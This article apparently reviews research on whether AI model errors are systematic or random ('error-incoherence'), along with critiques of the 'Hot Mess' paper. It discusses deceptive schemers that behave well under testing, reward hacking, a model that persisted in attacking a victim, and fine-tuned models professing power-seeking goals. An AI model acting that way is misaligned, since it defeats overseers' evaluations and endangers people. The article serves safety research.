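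| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Logarithmic score | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

The logarithmic version of the score is higher for a model that is right eight times out of nine than for one that spreads its answers evenly over the three options. The squared-error version has the same tendency, and Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both, so changing the formula does not remove the difficulty.

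The score can mislead, as a comparison of two imaginary models on 100 questions shows. The small model always gives the same wrong answer on 50 questions and misses each of the other 50 one time in five. On average it makes 60 errors, 10 of which are departures from its usual answer, so its logarithmic score is about 10/60, or 17%. The larger model always gives the same wrong answer on 5 questions and misses each of the other 95 one time in ten. On average it makes 14.5 errors, 9.5 of which are departures, so it scores about 66%. The larger model departs from its usual answers slightly less often, but its score is about four times as high because it makes far fewer consistent errors.

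Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, and the same was true on GPQA. Larger models therefore contradict themselves less, even where a larger share of their remaining errors is random. Most readers would expect the opposite from the title of the 2023 conjecture.

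The results of *Humanity's First Exam* also allow an estimate of the pass-or-fail version of error-incoherence for much newer models. The gap between the share of questions a model solves at least once in four tries and the share it solves all four times is 3.5 to 4 times the model's average variance, which puts error-incoherence at 25% to 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, about 20% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, and about 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The best model's remaining errors can therefore be overwhelmingly systematic, though planning or negotiation might give quite different figures.

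### Learning to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also built a toy version of an agent with a goal. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a valley-shaped mathematical function. The valley is much steeper in some directions than in others, which makes the route harder to follow. Each network learned from thousands of example runs, then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

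As the networks got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If advanced AI developed in the same order, an agent would have roughly the right goal well before it could reliably achieve it.

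This is a lot to infer from the experiment. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published on LessWrong, points out that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. They stopped in the wrong place because they couldn't follow the route, not because they were heading for a different valley. The variance also differs from that in the language-model tests. These networks always chose the most likely token, so the differences between their results came from the starting points, not from chance. A network can therefore have high variance here even if it fails in the same way every time from a given starting point.

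### Averaging over attempts

If errors are random, combining several attempts should cancel some of them out. Averaging E independent attempts leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by E. For example, a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Averaging nine attempts cuts the variance to 0.01, the total error from 0.10 to 0.02, and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/E rule with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 attempts per question and averaging up to 32 at a time.

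An agent can average repeated attempts at a forecast, but it can't do this as easily with actions. An agent managing a shop could estimate next week's lemonade sales nine times and order the average amount, but it couldn't send nine different emails to a supplier and then take back eight. Hägele and colleagues also say this method is harder to use for actions in general, because the world usually can't be reset between attempts. They expect other forms of error correction to reduce variance too.

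Averaging repeated answers does not correct a model that is consistently wrong. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models many versions of simple maths problems, changing the names and numbers, and took a majority vote over repeated attempts. The remaining errors were concentrated on a few inputs. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, it calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. Because voting removes most random errors, the study shows that systematic errors exist but not what share of all errors they make up.

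### How often the same error comes back

Other recent tests have found that many errors repeat. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that process mortgage applications, presents each question twice, with different documents each time. If Gemini got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral, the lowest of the models tested. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, not chance.

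The ratios don't establish that much. If Gemini failed on 10% of questions overall, a ratio of 10.7 would mean that about 54% of its failures on the first version recurred on the second. At a lower failure rate, the same ratio would mean that a smaller share recurred. A high ratio shows that errors cluster on certain questions, but that could also happen if the model finds those questions difficult and guesses differently each time.

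Comparing the wrong answers gives clearer evidence. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models could follow tangled paths in pictures and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model failed on the same picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that chance would rarely produce a match. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 46.5%, so in slightly more than half of its double failures the two answers differed in at least one colour.

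These results are consistent with the finding about long reasoning. Errors in following a path in a picture may come from one early misreading that every run shares, whereas repairing software involves many choices at which runs can diverge. A single figure for how random a model's errors are would hide this difference between tasks.

### The word "incoherence"

The LessWrong critique's main complaint is that the paper gave a technical measure the name of a broader everyday property. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of that model's error is variance, so it scores close to 1, or almost entirely incoherent, but it makes very few errors and could pursue a goal perfectly well. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent.

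One of the paper's authors, replying under the critique, agreed that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", but the later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues write that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent.

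Sohl-Dickstein defended the substance of the claim. He argued that a model whose few errors are nearly all variance would be in a much better position, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. That is an advantage if the danger comes from many copies working towards the same unwanted end. It is less reassuring if the danger is a single irreversible act, such as a nuclear launch, because one random failure is enough to cause it.

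The two sides also disagree about how to summarise the effect of model size. According to the critique, error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, since error-incoherence rose clearly with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two are the survey of 14 people and the toy networks. The third setting, which used language models, gave mixed results and deserves the most weight in a forecast about language models. Both sides accept that error-incoherence is linked to longer reasoning.

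### From wrong answers to wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI is more likely to pursue a wrong goal or to cause something like an industrial accident. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that a system has to be trained to pursue a goal at all, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave involve steadily pursuing one fixed objective.

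The critique replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and developers have built those. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that nearly every useful property takes work to train, and said this was his point, because developers work hard to reduce the total number of errors but put no real pressure on whether the remaining ones are bias or variance. That answers the objection, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining errors to be mostly variance rather than bias.

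Most of the tasks also reveal little about a model's goals. For example, a model that always picks the wrong option on a chemistry question has a consistent false belief, which need not reflect its goals. The critique adds that the paper rules out, by assumption, deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide an unwanted goal until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended, which the measure would count as bias. This is true if the test gives the schemer a reason to act. But if the schemer behaves well throughout the test apart from a few careless mistakes, its measured errors will be almost all variance. A model that recognises tests could therefore get the score that the paper treats as more reassuring.

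The harmful behaviour of Mythos 5 shows how much error-incoherence depends on the situation. When stopping the attack is the target, the model's error-incoherence was 0 in the replays with the most evidence that the victim was real, because it never stopped and all of its error was bias. When those replays also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 88% of runs and its error-incoherence was 0.88. The instruction made the model much safer but its remaining failures much less predictable. All these runs started from one saved point, which probably made them more alike than fresh attempts would be.

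Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the mechanism behind the trends and that measuring bias requires a target, which open-ended goals lack. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was not a serious problem in their tasks. If developers reward the wrong thing, however, better training removes the first part and the variance but leaves the second, so a very capable model would be consistently wrong. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals.

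A more direct way to study goals is to ask about them repeatedly. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that a coherent model should have no reason to answer in conflicting ways, on matters such as high-stakes advice, AI safety and the model's own motives. They asked each question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the replies into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, gave an average of 1.06 positions per question. Each model gave a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The researchers caution that a good score doesn't prove a model is coherent, because they left out questions where variation could be excused.

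Models trained on a narrow bad habit, which safety researchers use as stand-ins for misaligned AI, were much less consistent. One of them, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Asked about hidden goals, it claimed in one reply to seek maximum power and in another to break rules to save lives. It had also become worse at maths, so lost ability may explain some of the inconsistency. Versions trained on politically slanted economics answers kept their maths scores but were still less consistent than the original. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of harmless data, consistency returned to normal, which suggests that the narrow training caused the drop. They ran only a few such trials, and none shows how consistent a model would be if it had learned a bad goal from broad training.
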